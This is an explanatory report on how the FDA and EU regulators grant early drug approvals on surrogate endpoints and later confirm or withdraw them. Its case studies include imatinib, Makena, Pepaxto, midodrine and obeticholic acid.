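By then, laboratories could measure viral load, the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood. In a study of about 1,600 infected men, 80% of those with the highest viral loads developed AIDS within six years, compared with about 5% of those with the lowest. This was only the kind of correlation that had misled cardiologists. Pooled treatment trials with more than 5,000 patients provided stronger support, as larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load were associated with fewer AIDS illnesses and deaths.

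FDA gave the HIV drug indinavir accelerated approval in March 1996, when researchers were already enrolling patients in a randomised trial that later confirmed its benefit. All 1,156 patients took two older drugs, and half also took indinavir. The trial's overseers stopped it in February 1997, eleven months after the approval, because 6% of the indinavir group had developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the others.

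FDA then began granting accelerated approval to HIV drugs that suppressed the virus for 24 weeks and ordinary approval to those that suppressed it for 48. Later HIV drugs, like many cancer drugs, therefore converted to ordinary approval without survival results of their own. But by then, trials that counted deaths had linked viral suppression to survival, and the endpoints that FDA accepts for cancer drugs often lack such a link.

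The conversion record for this group is good. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, 65% of approvals in the first ten years were for infectious diseases, and FDA has converted 44 of the 52 drugs approved between 1992 and 2001. In Ronnebaum's figures, FDA had verified 31 of 37 applications for infectious diseases (84%) by the end of 2025, compared with 120 of 205 for cancer (59%). Part of this gap exists because the cancer approvals are newer on average and more of them are still open.

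### Imatinib

Chronic myeloid leukaemia begins when two chromosomes exchange pieces and create a faulty gene, which produces an always-active enzyme that makes blood cells multiply. Imatinib blocks this enzyme. On older drugs, only 10–20% of patients lived ten years. A stem-cell transplant could cure the disease, but fewer than half of patients qualified, according to Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues (2026), in *From fatal disease to functional cure*.

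Researchers first gave imatinib to patients in June 1998, in a phase 1 trial of 83 people who could not tolerate the standard drug, interferon, or for whom it had failed. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 mg a day. Phase 2 trials in every stage of the disease confirmed the effect. Researchers also measured cytogenetic response by counting the marrow cells that still carried the abnormal chromosome. Earlier work with interferon had suggested that eliminating these cells was worthwhile.

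FDA approved imatinib for chronic myelogenous leukemia in May 2001, less than three months after the company applied (Oncology NEWS International's *Gleevec Is Approved for Chronic Myelogenous Leukemia*). The approval covered patients with advanced disease and those whose interferon treatment had failed. The agency based its decision on blood counts and cytogenetic responses, before anyone had shown that patients lived longer.

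The randomised trial, IRIS, had already finished enrolling by then. It compared imatinib with interferon plus a chemotherapy drug in newly diagnosed patients, and enrolled 1,106 people in seven months from June 2000. After a median of 19 months, the abnormal chromosome had become undetectable in 74% of the imatinib group and 9% of the comparison group. Fewer patients on imatinib had progressed to advanced disease.

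At that point there was no difference in survival. *Cancer treatment with kinase inhibitors* reports that 318 of the 553 patients in the comparison group had already switched to imatinib, most because they could not tolerate interferon. After ten years, 83.3% of those who started on imatinib were alive, against 78.8% of those who started on interferon. Because so many patients had switched, the randomised comparison did not measure how much imatinib extends life. The best evidence on that is the historical rise in ten-year survival from below 20% to around 80%, including among patients who switched to the drug early. Comparisons with past patients are usually weak evidence, but improvements in general care could hardly explain a change of that size.

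FDA was still cautious and again used accelerated approval when it approved imatinib for newly diagnosed patients in December 2002, on 12 months of IRIS data. Johnson, Bross and colleagues explain that the follow-up was short for such a slowly developing disease, and that the results could look different if the drug stopped working after 18 months or two years. The company had to report on the trial every year for six more years. Full approval for patients whose earlier treatment had failed took about two and a half years, and *New FDA Approvals* (2004) reported it in February 2004.

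Later drugs for the same leukaemia show the limits of cytogenetic response as a surrogate. Dasatinib, nilotinib and bosutinib act on the same enzyme as imatinib and produce faster and deeper responses. Yet according to Hochhaus and colleagues, none has improved survival over imatinib as a first treatment, and they have different side effects. Cytogenetic response was a good guide when the alternative was a drug that seldom produced one, but it is much less useful for choosing between two drugs that both work.

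### The first COVID-19 vaccine in the EU

The European Commission granted its first conditional authorisation for a COVID-19 vaccine, BioNTech and Pfizer's Comirnaty, on 21 December 2020. Here the large randomised trial came before sale, with about 44,000 people assigned to vaccine or placebo. Among some 36,000 participants with no sign of earlier infection, 8 vaccinated people and 162 on placebo fell ill with COVID-19 at least a week after the second dose, which is an efficacy of 95%.

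The companies had established efficacy by counting cases of illness rather than by using a surrogate such as antibody levels, and they could do so within months because the virus was spreading fast. The authorisation was conditional because other data were incomplete. Half the participants had been followed for less than about two months after their second dose, so nobody knew how long protection would last. There had also been too few severe cases to measure precisely how well the vaccine prevented them.

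Most of the specific obligations concerned manufacturing. The companies had to supply more data on the vaccine's active substance, on two fatty ingredients that enclose it and on quality control, mostly by July 2021. They also had to submit the final trial report by December 2023.

Once the vaccine was available, the companies began offering it to the placebo group. They collected about six months of data before too few unvaccinated participants remained for comparison. Efficacy over that period was 91%, with 77 cases in the vaccine group and 850 in the placebo group. Severe cases numbered one and 30, respectively.

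The Commission converted the authorisation to a standard one in October 2022, after 22 months, by which time hundreds of millions of people had received the vaccine. The final trial report was still outstanding, but the EMA no longer considered it essential to judging the vaccine's benefits and risks.

Use of the vaccine also revealed a rare harm that the trial had missed, inflammation of the heart. In July 2021, the EMA concluded that the vaccine could cause it, mostly in young men and in fewer than one in 10,000 people overall. The trial vaccinated about 22,000 people, so it could have ruled out only harms more common than about one in 7,000.

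### Why confirmation came in these cases

In leukaemia and HIV, the early measure was close to the cause of the illness. Viral load is the amount of the virus that destroys the immune system, and the abnormal chromosome marks the leukaemia cells. Tumour shrinkage is a less direct measure. The Comirnaty trial directly measured cases of COVID-19, the illness the vaccine was meant to prevent.

The effects were also large. For *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organisations about what predicts success. The interviewees said a large effect on the surrogate was a good sign. Bad signs included a small effect, a poorly designed confirmatory trial, and the use of accelerated approval to salvage a drug that had failed to earn ordinary approval. These opinions come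 from a small group, but they fit the cases here.

The cases differed more in how quickly outcomes appeared. Patients with advanced HIV fell ill within months, as did unvaccinated people during the pandemic winter. Chronic myeloid leukaemia progresses slowly, and IRIS produced an early result mainly because the difference between the drugs was so large.

In all three cases, the decisive trial had already started when the regulator acted. A 2018 analysis of 93 cancer indications, which Precision Medicine Online describes, found that FDA verified the benefit after a median of 3.1 years when a confirmatory trial was running at approval, and 5.5 years when none was. Starting trials early probably speeds up confirmation, but some of the difference may be because companies invest sooner in drugs they expect to succeed.

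### The estimate of 263,000 years of life

Defenders of accelerated approval argue for adding up what happened to patients instead of counting successful and failed drugs, because doctors prescribe some drugs far more than others. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (Patterson and colleagues, 2024), written by staff at an industry-funded policy group, cites FDA's estimate that cancer patients got life-saving drugs a median of 3.1 years earlier than they otherwise would have.

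The main attempt to estimate the years of life gained through accelerated approval covers cancer drugs from 2006 to 2022. *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* uses much the same method as Naci and colleagues and concludes that about 911,000 patients gained some 263,000 years of life from 69 products. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 years. Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs, paid for the study and carried it out with the consultancy Evidera. The company's *Cancer patients need more time. Accelerated approval helps give them that* says the total would reach 382,000 years if the count ran to 2026.

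The Johnson & Johnson estimate is more than three times the total that Naci and colleagues calculated for Medicare patients, because it covers patients of all ages over a longer period. Dividing the years gained by the number of patients gives closer figures, about three and a half months each in the Johnson & Johnson study and about five months in the Naci study. Drugs for rare diseases account for 55% of the Johnson & Johnson total but only 29% of the patients, so the benefit is concentrated here too.

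Naci and colleagues object that the company's researchers left out 47% of eligible indications, used non-randomised studies as well as randomised trials, and did not explain how their proprietary database produced the patient numbers. Leaving out drugs without survival data would not inflate the total if those drugs had no effect on survival, but it would hide any that shortened lives. Both teams also assumed that patients in ordinary care gain as much as patients in trials, which is uncertain because companies often run confirmatory trials in people at an earlier stage of disease.

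Estimates of the benefit from accelerated approval can depend heavily on which drugs are counted. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, a conference abstract, claims a gain of nearly 160,000 years of life for about 233,000 breast cancer patients, or roughly eight months each. That figure covers only drugs that later converted to regular approval, which excludes every failure. Naci and colleagues included the failures and found a gain of 1,648 years among 31,245 Medicare patients with breast cancer, or less than three weeks each.

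Peter Marks, then head of FDA's centre for biological products, defended even some of the failures. At a 2024 event, he said that a drug may work even if its trial could not show it, and that one cancer drug had left the market and returned, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Every Second Counts*. He probably meant gemtuzumab ozogamicin, a leukaemia drug that its maker withdrew in 2010 and FDA approved again in 2017 at a lower dose.

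The most doubtful assumption the company's researchers make is that, without accelerated approval, patients would have waited until the actual date of full approval. A company with no sales might have finished its trial sooner, or a small one might have run out of money and abandoned the drug. The assumption also means that if a company takes an extra year to confirm a good drug, the model adds another year of survival gains to the benefit of early approval, even though the drug was on sale throughout and the delay helped no one.

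## Makena and midodrine, late trials and slow withdrawal

When FDA approved indinavir and imatinib, their makers were already running decisive trials, and results followed within two years. The confirmatory trial for Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, was also under way when FDA approved the drug in February 2011. Its results took another eight years and showed no benefit. FDA then took four more years to remove the drug from the market.

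### The evidence behind Makena

About one in ten US births is preterm, meaning before 37 weeks of pregnancy, and these babies are more likely to die or have lasting disabilities. Women who have had one preterm birth are at higher risk of another. Makena contains hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a synthetic hormone that FDA first approved for other uses in 1956, when companies had to show only that a drug was safe. Women received weekly injections starting around the fifth month of pregnancy, up to 20 in all.

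The evidence for approval came from a trial at 19 American university centres between 1999 and 2002. Researchers randomly assigned 463 women with a previous preterm birth to injections of the hormone or a placebo. The trial's monitors recommended stopping it early because of the results.

| Delivered before | Hormone (310 women) | Placebo (153 women) |
|---|---|---|
| 37 weeks | 37% | 55% |
| 35 weeks | 21% | 31% |
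| 32 weeks | 12% | 20% |

The placebo group did much worse than the researchers had expected. They had planned for a preterm rate of 37% without treatment and hoped to lower it to 25%, according to FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022). The rate among treated women was close to that 37%. Either these women were at unusually high risk and the hormone helped them, or the placebo group's rate was high by chance, and one trial could not show which.

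The trial also measured the wrong outcome for ordinary approval. It tracked time of delivery, an intermediate clinical endpoint, but what matters is the baby's health, which time of delivery predicts unevenly. A few more weeks in the womb can greatly help a baby who would otherwise arrive before 28 weeks, but they matter less for one who would arrive at 35 or 36 weeks, where most of the hormone's effect appeared. Doctors also understand the causes of preterm labour poorly. If something harmful in the womb triggers it, a drug that prolongs the pregnancy could leave the baby worse off.

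FDA's outside advisers considered these problems in 2006, when Makena's first owner applied for approval. They voted 16 to 5 that delivery before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate for the baby's health, but accepted delivery before 35 weeks (13 to 8) and before 32 weeks (20 to 1). At FDA's request, the company also counted the babies who had died or suffered serious complications. The rate was lower in the treated group (11.9% against 17.2%), but the difference could easily have been due to chance. FDA did not approve the drug in its first two rounds of review. In the third, after new data had appeared on babies born only a few weeks early, FDA accepted the 37-week measure.

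### Why the confirmatory trial went abroad

The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, was nearly four times as large, with 1,708 women at 93 sites. After FDA approved Makena, recruitment in the United States became difficult because women could get the drug without joining a trial. The company enrolled about three quarters of the participants in other countries, including Russia and Ukraine. The trial took nearly ten years.

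The company announced the result in March 2019. Among the babies of treated women, 5.4% died or had one of the listed complications, compared with 5.2% in the placebo group. The hormone did not delay delivery either. Contemporary OB/GYN's *FDA advisory panel votes to withdraw approval of premature birth prevention drug* (2022) reports that the risk of birth before 35 weeks was 0.95 times that on placebo, a difference well within chance. PROLONG had failed to reproduce even the effect on which FDA based the approval, a failure the agency's staff called highly unusual.

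Approval had driven the trial abroad, and the company later discounted the result mainly because the participants were foreign. Makena would have passed FDORA's test of having a trial underway before approval, so its history better supports the stricter option in FDA's draft guidance, which is to complete enrolment before approval.

### The old withdrawal procedure

In October 2019, the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned FDA to withdraw Makena, according to its health research director (Carome, 2022, *Presentation at the FDA’s October 17-19, 2022, Hearing*). FDA's advisers met the same month. All 16 agreed that PROLONG had not verified a benefit to babies, and 13 found no substantial evidence that the drug prevented preterm birth, but they voted only 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawal. The trade publication Pink Sheet headlined its report *Makena Withdrawal Dilemma* (2019). A year later,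 FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw the drug.

The company objected, which set off the procedure that applied before FDORA. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, describes it from the inside, since Celia Witten was the FDA official who ran the hearing:

1. The drug centre sent the company a notice with its grounds for withdrawal, on 5 October 2020.
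2. The company had 15 days to ask for a hearing and took nine. It then had 30 days to submit its evidence, obtained an extension, and filed in early December.
3. FDA's leadership granted the hearing in August 2021. The acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, had stepped aside because of her earlier involvement with the drug, so the chief scientist made the decision.
4. Witten spent the following year settling disputes over documents, drafting questions and choosing a panel.
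5. The hearing took place over three days in October 2022. The drug centre and the company questioned each other, 20 members of the public spoke, and the panel voted.
6. Witten recommended withdrawal in January 2023, and both sides had until March to respond.
7. The commissioner and the chief scientist made the final decision in April 2023.

In Witten's account, all the fixed deadlines up to the hearing applied to the company, which used about two of the 30 months between the proposal and the decision. FDA and its preparations took most of the rest. Makena remained approved throughout, although the company reported that use had fallen 45% since the PROLONG result was published.

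### The company's defence

By the time of the hearing, Makena belonged to Covis Pharma, its fifth owner. Covis conceded that PROLONG had not verified a benefit to babies. It argued that the women in PROLONG were at lower risk than those in the American trial and differed from them in race, education, marital status and drug use. The lower rate of preterm birth in the placebo group would also have made a real effect harder to detect.

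FDA's statisticians found no sign in either trial that the drug worked better in higher-risk women, whether they looked at Black women or at women whose earlier baby had come very early. In PROLONG, the American participants did no better on the drug than the foreign ones. Such tests miss modest differences, especially in a trial of 463 women, so they could not exclude some advantage in one group. But the findings removed the main evidence for Covis's explanation. Dr Ellenberg, a panel member, added that if PROLONG had merely been too small, its results should at least have favoured the drug somewhat.

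Covis then proposed to keep Makena available to a high-risk group of women while it ran another trial. Its evidence was an analysis of 87 of the 1,708 women in PROLONG, using a new outcome, the time from joining the trial to delivery. Covis called this analysis hypothesis-generating. In an earlier submission, it had defined its high-risk group partly by choosing hospitals according to how often women on placebo had delivered early there. This method favours the drug because the placebo group in some hospitals will do badly by chance, and any treatment will look good by comparison.

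Covis and FDA also disagreed about whether approval would help or hinder another trial. Covis cited a survey in which 78% of doctors said they would be likely to recommend a placebo-controlled trial of an approved product. FDA pointed out that the survey question did not say whether the product was approved for the condition under study. Most of the panel expected women to avoid a trial if they could get the drug outside it. The patient representative said that in those circumstances she would "find a way to get it".

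### What patients and doctors wanted

Several women told the hearing that Makena had helped them. A woman who has lost a baby to preterm birth may reasonably accept 20 injections for a small chance of avoiding another loss, and Makena was the only drug approved for this purpose. But a single successful pregnancy is weak evidence that a drug works, because even in the trial that favoured Makena, 45% of the women on placebo reached 37 weeks.

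The argument from fairness was harder to answer. Preterm birth is more common among Black women in the United States, and the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance told the hearing that evidence from American women of colour should count for more than a lack of effect in white European women. But Elise Erickson, a nurse-midwife and researcher at the University of Arizona, warned against assuming that a hormone suited Black women because of their race, and said the proposal needed more data, collected with the women's consent.

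Many doctors also wanted to keep the option of prescribing Makena. Professional guidelines still supported the drug, although Pink Sheet noted that the two main societies behind them did not testify at the hearing. FDA answered that Makena's status as the only approved treatment had strongly influenced the guidelines. Doctors took approval as a sign that the drug worked, so the agency could hardly cite their use of it as a reason to keep it approved.

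Makena's known side effects included blood clots and depression. A recent study had also reported more cancer in people whose mothers had received the hormone during pregnancy, but FDA considered that evidence uncertain. If Makena had worked, FDA would probably not have removed it for its side effects.

### The vote and the burden of proof

The panel voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit. Thirteen members said the available evidence did not show that Makena prevented preterm birth, one said it did and one abstained. The panel then voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market during another trial. Covis complained about the wording of the last question, according to Pink Sheet's *Makena Panel Vote Adversely Influenced By Framing Of Withdrawal Question, Covis Says*. Covis later agreed to withdraw the drug but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales. FDA made the withdrawal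 of Makena and its eight generic versions effective immediately.

Few panel members thought that anyone had proved Makena useless. Ellenberg said that no study can prove the complete absence of an effect, and that the two trials together had put everyone "back to square zero". The member who abstained did so for the same reason. The outcome therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. If FDA had to show that an approved drug did not work, Makena could have stayed on the market for another decade, roughly how long the agency expected a new trial to take. US law requires the company to show that a drug works before approval. FDA's position was that the company should still have to show this after an early approval, which meant that Makena had to be withdrawn.

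FDA announced the decision in early April 2023, 12 years and two months after approving Makena, just over four years after the failed trial and two and a half years after the proposal to withdraw it. Two thirds of Makena's time on the market had passed before the PROLONG result, so even an immediate withdrawal would have come eight years after approval.

### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

FDA had dealt with the same argument about uncertainty a decade earlier, with bevacizumab (Avastin). It granted the drug accelerated approval in February 2008 for use with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel in advanced breast cancer. In the trial that supported the approval, the combination had delayed tumour growth by more than five months. Later trials with other chemotherapy found shorter delays, and none showed that women lived longer. FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in December 2010.

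The maker, Genentech, contested it. At a hearing in June 2011, women with advanced cancer said the drug was keeping them alive, and some of them may have been right. The average gain in a trial can be close to zero even if a few patients do very well. But neither Genentech nor FDA had a test to identify such patients in advance, and all patients faced side effects such as severe bleeding and high blood pressure.

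Genentech argued that the approval should stand while it remained uncertain whether the drug helped. The commissioner rejected this argument in November 2011, reasoning that a drug should lose its accelerated approval if later studies do not confirm the benefit, unless there are unusual circumstances. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide)* (2024) quotes her reasoning at length as a precedent.

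Withdrawing bevacizumab's breast cancer approval took about 11 months from the proposal, while Makena's withdrawal later took 30 months under the same rules. The old procedure could move fairly quickly when FDA's leadership scheduled the hearing soon. Bevacizumab also stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer if the patient or an insurer would pay, whereas Makena had no other approved use.

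### Pepaxto under the new rules

Melphalan flufenamide, sold as Pepaxto by the Swedish company Oncopeptides, is a chemotherapy drug for multiple myeloma. The FDA granted it accelerated approval on 26 February 2021 for patients who had already had at least four treatments. The evidence came from 97 patients, with no comparison group. Disease markers fell far enough to count as a response in 23.7% of them. These responses lasted a median of 4.2 months, and no patient had a complete response.

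The confirmatory trial was almost finished, and Oncopeptides sent FDA the main results ten weeks later. Researchers had randomly assigned 495 patients to Pepaxto or pomalidomide, an established myeloma drug, each with a steroid. Median time to progression was two months longer on Pepaxto, but the difference was not statistically significant. Median survival was 19.7 months on Pepaxto and 25.0 months on pomalidomide. At the time of that analysis, 47.6% of the Pepaxto group and 43.4% of the pomalidomide group had died.

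The survival difference could have been chance too. The estimated risk of death was 10% higher on Pepaxto, but the data were compatible with anything from 15% lower to 44% higher. After nearly three years of follow-up, the estimated increase was 14%, still not statistically significant. FDA regarded this as a warning, partly because Pepaxto damages the bone marrow more than pomalidomide does, which may leave patients less able to tolerate their next treatment. The extra deaths were most noticeable more than 60 days after the last dose.

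FDA alerted doctors in July 2021. In October, Oncopeptides stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States at the agency's request and asked FDA to withdraw the approval, but in January 2022 it took the request back. By then it had reanalysed the trial, counting 29 pomalidomide patients with unconfirmed progression as having progressed. This made the delay in progression statistically significant. The original plan agreed with FDA did not allow this change, and survival was still worse on Pepaxto in the reanalysis. FDA's cancer advisers voted 14 to 2 in September 2022 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks.

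The two who disagreed thought that Pepaxto might help some patients. Oncopeptides suggested that these might be people aged 75 and over and those who had not had a stem-cell transplant. Joshua Richter, a myeloma specialist quoted in OncLive's *FDA Confirms Decision to Withdraw Melphalan Flufenamide Approval in Multiple Myeloma*, said that people who have run out of treatments may judge a risky drug differently from people at an earlier stage. He said he always wished for more drugs, but he expected the loss of Pepaxto to matter little because newer treatments were available. The FDA decision did not affect Pepaxto's separate authorisation in the EU.

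FDORA had become law by the time the drug centre proposed withdrawal in July 2023. Oncopeptides appealed in writing in August and at an online meeting in October. The commissioner's delegate had to be someone who had not worked on the proposal and did not report to anyone who had. The commissioner chose Peter Marks, head of the biological products centre, who withdrew the approval on 23 February 2024. Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, count it as the third accelerated approval that FDA itself had withdrawn, after bevacizumab and Makena, and the first under the new procedure.

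| Drug | Accelerated approval | Proposal to withdraw | End of approval | Proposal to end | Approval to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bevacizumab (breast cancer) | February 2008 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Makena | February 2011 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months | 12 years 2 months |
| Pepaxto | February 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7½ months | 3 years |
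| Midodrine | September 1996 | August 2010 | None | – | – |

Pepaxto's withdrawal took seven and a half months from FDA's formal proposal, far less than Makena's, but that period excludes the advisers' meeting, which came before the proposal, whereas Makena's second panel met during the proceeding. Pepaxto was withdrawn 33 months after its failed trial, compared with 49 months for Makena, and most of the 33 months passed before FDA formally proposed withdrawal. FDORA shortened the stage that follows a proposal but set no deadline for making one. The delay did less harm than it might have because Oncopeptides had stopped US sales less than six months after submitting the trial results.

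### Midodrine and the missing study

Midodrine treats orthostatic hypotension, a sharp fall in blood pressure when a person stands up. Some patients become dizzy or faint, and the worst affected can hardly leave their beds. The drug raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. FDA granted accelerated approval to Shire's version, ProAmatine, in September 1996 because it raised patients' standing blood pressure. Shire then had to show that the higher pressure helped patients in daily life.

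Eleven years after midodrine's accelerated approval, nobody had shown that it had a clinical benefit. FDA Law Blog's *Is FDA Poised to Withdraw the First Subpart H Approval?* (2007) describes midodrine as the accelerated approval with the longest outstanding study requirement. That August, FDA had written to all the companies selling midodrine, saying that Shire had not met the requirement and threatening to withdraw Shire's approval and those of the generic versions that depended on it.

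The threat covered the generic makers, but the duty to run the studies came with Shire's approval. A generic maker shows that its product matches the original and relies on the original's trials, even when that evidence is incomplete. Five companies were selling generic midodrine by 2010, and each would have benefited from a successful study that another had paid for. Shire would have paid for the studies while its competitors shared the sales.

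FDA had noticed the problem of incentives, and in 2007 it asked for public comment on how three-year exclusivity, the protection from competition that US law can give a company for certain new clinical studies, might apply to generic midodrine. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Comments Concerning Midodrine HCl Exclusivity Issues* (2008) followed up on the matter. Exclusivity might have given a company a reason to pay for a study, but three more years passed without one that satisfied the agency.

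When FDA proposed withdrawal in August 2010, it said that the required studies had not been done. Shire said that it had run trials, but that FDA considered them inconclusive and wanted more, according to BioCentury's *ProAmatine midodrine hydrocholride regulatory update* (2010). The company had already told FDA in November 2009 that it planned to withdraw ProAmatine at the end of September 2010. With Shire gone, FDA would have had only the generic makers to press, none of which had shown a benefit either.

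The proposal to withdraw midodrine was FDA's first to withdraw any accelerated approval, according to DAIC's *FDA Proposes Withdrawal of Low Blood Pressure Drug* (2010). The agency told patients not to stop taking midodrine without consulting their doctors. It also planned an expanded-access programme to let existing patients keep getting the drug, according to I.M. Matters' *Hypotension drug faces withdrawal* (2010). Patients and doctors protested anyway, and within weeks FDA said midodrine would remain available while it sought the missing data.

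The midodrine protesters had a better case than Makena's defenders in one respect. Low blood pressure on standing is a daily problem, so a patient can stop the drug, find that the dizziness returns, and start it again. Expectation and natural variation in the illness can mislead the patient, but this experience is still more informative than a single pregnancy. Midodrine also had few alternatives, so withdrawing it because companies had not done their studies could have left patients bedridden again.

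The same feature should have made the study easier. Researchers could have given each patient midodrine in some weeks and a placebo in other weeks, in random order, and measured how well they coped with ordinary activities. Such a trial needs far fewer participants than one like PROLONG and does not require years of waiting for rare outcomes. Weak incentives and disagreement over what would count as proof therefore explain the long delay better than scientific difficulty does. FDA's only strong sanction, withdrawing approval, would have hurt patients more than companies, and when the agency backed down in 2010, the companies saw how reluctant it was to use that sanction.

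In the autumn of 2019, 23 years after approving midodrine, FDA still allowed it on the market although later studies had not confirmed a clinical benefit. Covis cited this as a precedent for keeping Makena on the market. FDA's staff replied that each drug had to be judged on its own evidence, and that no midodrine study had failed to reproduce the effect behind the drug's approval, as PROLONG had for Makena. FDA proposed withdrawing midodrine in 2010 but has never done so, and generic versions remain on sale.

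## Obeticholic acid and ataluren, where Europe and the United States acted differently

Midodrine is still on sale partly because an American approval does not lapse on its own, as a European conditional authorisation can. Obeticholic acid (Ocaliva) allows a fairly direct comparison of the two systems because FDA and the European Commission both approved it in 2016 on the same early trial, then waited for the same confirmatory trial. Ataluren (Translarna), which Europe authorised and FDA refused, shows how Europe's annual renewal works when a company keeps contesting the evidence.

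### The liver test behind Ocaliva

In primary biliary cholangitis, the immune system slowly destroys the small bile ducts inside the liver. Bile builds up and scars the liver, and some patients eventually need a transplant or die. About 130,000 Americans have the disease, most of them women. The standard treatment is another bile acid, ursodeoxycholic acid, but about 40% of patients respond incompletely or not at all, and about 5% cannot tolerate it. Before Ocaliva, these patients had no other approved drug.

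Companies could not easily measure deaths and transplants in a disease this slow, so they measured two substances in the blood. Alkaline phosphatase is an enzyme that rises when bile cannot drain, and bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears. In the early trial, a patient counted as a responder if, after a year, alkaline phosphatase was below 1.67 times the upper limit of normal and had fallen by at least 15%, and bilirubin was normal. Among the 216 patients who took at least one dose, 46–47% on obeticholic acid responded, compared with 10% on placebo.

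The result depended mostly on the enzyme, because about nine in ten patients had normal bilirubin at the start. The evidence that lowering the enzyme helps came from retrospective studies of people taking ursodeoxycholic acid, in which patients whose enzyme level fell lived longer without a transplant. Those patients may have had milder disease, which could explain both the better response and the longer survival. A different drug could also lower the enzyme while harming the liver in another way. This was a real possibility with obeticholic acid, which is chemically closer to the bile acids that damage liver cells than to the gentler ones.

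FDA approved Ocaliva on 27 May 2016 for every stage of the disease, although about 93% of the patients in the trial had early disease. The agency reasoned that the disease was rare, that these patients had no effective alternative, and that treatment at any stage could be expected to help (FDA 2024, a briefing document for its outside advisers). The EU followed with a conditional authorisation in December.

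Reports from doctors soon showed a problem with the broad label. In 2017, FDA learned of patients with advanced cirrhosis whose livers had failed, mostly after taking doses meant for people without cirrhosis. It added its most serious warning in February 2018. Reports continued, and FDA eventually identified 25 cases of liver failure in patients on the correct dose, all of whom had cirrhosis. In May 2021, it told doctors not to prescribe the drug to patients with advanced cirrhosis or signs of high pressure in the veins around the liver.

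### COBALT

The confirmatory trial, COBALT, had enrolled its first patient in December 2014, well before either approval. Investigators at 116 sites in 27 countries randomly assigned 334 patients to obeticholic acid (168) or placebo (166). The company, Intercept, planned to run the trial until 127 patients had died, received a transplant or suffered one of several specified signs of liver failure. That number gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting a 40% reduction in the rate of these events.

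By August 2019, Intercept had reported that 51% of participants had dropped out. It proposed comparing the treated patients with untreated patients from outside the trial, but FDA objected that the two groups might not be comparable. In December 2020, the committee monitoring the unblinded data advised the company to stop enrolling because the trial had no prospect of showing that the drug worked. It reported no safety concerns.

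Intercept then asked to give everyone in the trial the drug openly. FDA insisted on keeping the placebo group but let the company widen the definition of a bad outcome so that the trial would have enough events. The new definition included milder events, such as a low platelet count together with an enlarged spleen. COBALT closed in December 2021 with 151 events under the new definition and 96 under the old one. *Obeticholic Acid and Other Farnesoid-X-Receptor (FXR) Agonists* attributes the closure to the impossibility of running a long placebo-controlled trial while patients could get treatment commercially.

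The table gives hazard ratios (the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio below 1 favours the drug. The right-hand column covers the 149 patients who could still have taken the drug under FDA's 2021 restrictions.

| Outcome | All 334 patients | 149 patients still eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Any event, expanded definition | 0.84 (0.61–1.16) | 0.88 (0.47–1.65) |
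| Any event, original definition | 1.01 (0.68–1.51) | Leaned towards placebo |
| Transplant or death | 1.18 (0.72–1.93) | 4.77 (1.03–22.09) |

The figure of 1.01 comes from EMA (2024), which does not state which definition it used. The width of the interval fits about 96 events, so the definition is almost certainly the original one. The drug looked slightly helpful only under the expanded definition, where the placebo group's extra events were mostly changes in blood tests and scans, along with some symptoms that doctors had to judge. The obeticholic acid group had more deaths and transplants.

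The ratio of 4.77 is alarming but fragile, because it rests on 11 patients in the drug group and two in the placebo group. Two of the deaths on the drug were from lymphoma and a brain haemorrhage, which the drug may not have caused. But six of the eight patients who received transplants had no cirrhosis when they joined, and FDA's reviewers did not expect such patients to need a new liver within a few years. Specialists who did not know which treatment each patient was taking judged that it had possibly or probably injured the liver in 18 patients on obeticholic acid and eight on placebo. Severe itching was nearly three times as common on the drug.

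### When patients on placebo can get the drug

Once Ocaliva was on sale, patients in COBALT could get it by prescription. Doctors could also guess who was on placebo, because the drug lowers an enzyme that they routinely measure. In the placebo group, 26 patients (16%) started the marketed drug. Another 13 patients in the drug group left the trial to take it, although they were already receiving the same drug in the trial.

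Researchers normally count patients in the group they were first assigned to, whatever they take later. If researchers moved or excluded patients who switch treatments, the groups would no longer be comparable, because those patients are often the ones whose disease is getting worse. But counting them in their original group makes the drug look less effective than it is, as in the imatinib trial.

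By a rough calculation, if obeticholic acid cut the rate of events by 40%, as Intercept had assumed, and 16% of the placebo group took it from the first day, the trial would on average show a reduction of about 36%. But patients assigned to the drug also took it for only about 29 of the 40 months that researchers followed them. If the protection ended when they stopped taking it, the apparent reduction would shrink to about 24%, and even with 151 events the trial would have had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

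COBALT could therefore have missed a useful effect, and switching was only part of the cause. Patients stopped their tablets mostly because of side effects, including itching caused by the drug. Only half of the participants were still in the trial when it closed. The *Austrian Society of Gastroenterology and Hepatology (ÖGGH) consensus on primary biliary cholangitis* gives high drop-out in the placebo group as the cause, but in FDA's figures the two groups left the trial at nearly the same rate. The groups differed in how many patients stopped their tablets to take the marketed drug or on their doctor's decision.

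Intercept argued that all this made the trial uninterpretable. It also pointed out that more placebo patients had been followed by telephone twice a year instead of in clinics every three months, so researchers might have missed some of their milder events. FDA answered that deaths and transplants are hard to miss, and that the drug did worst on these outcomes.

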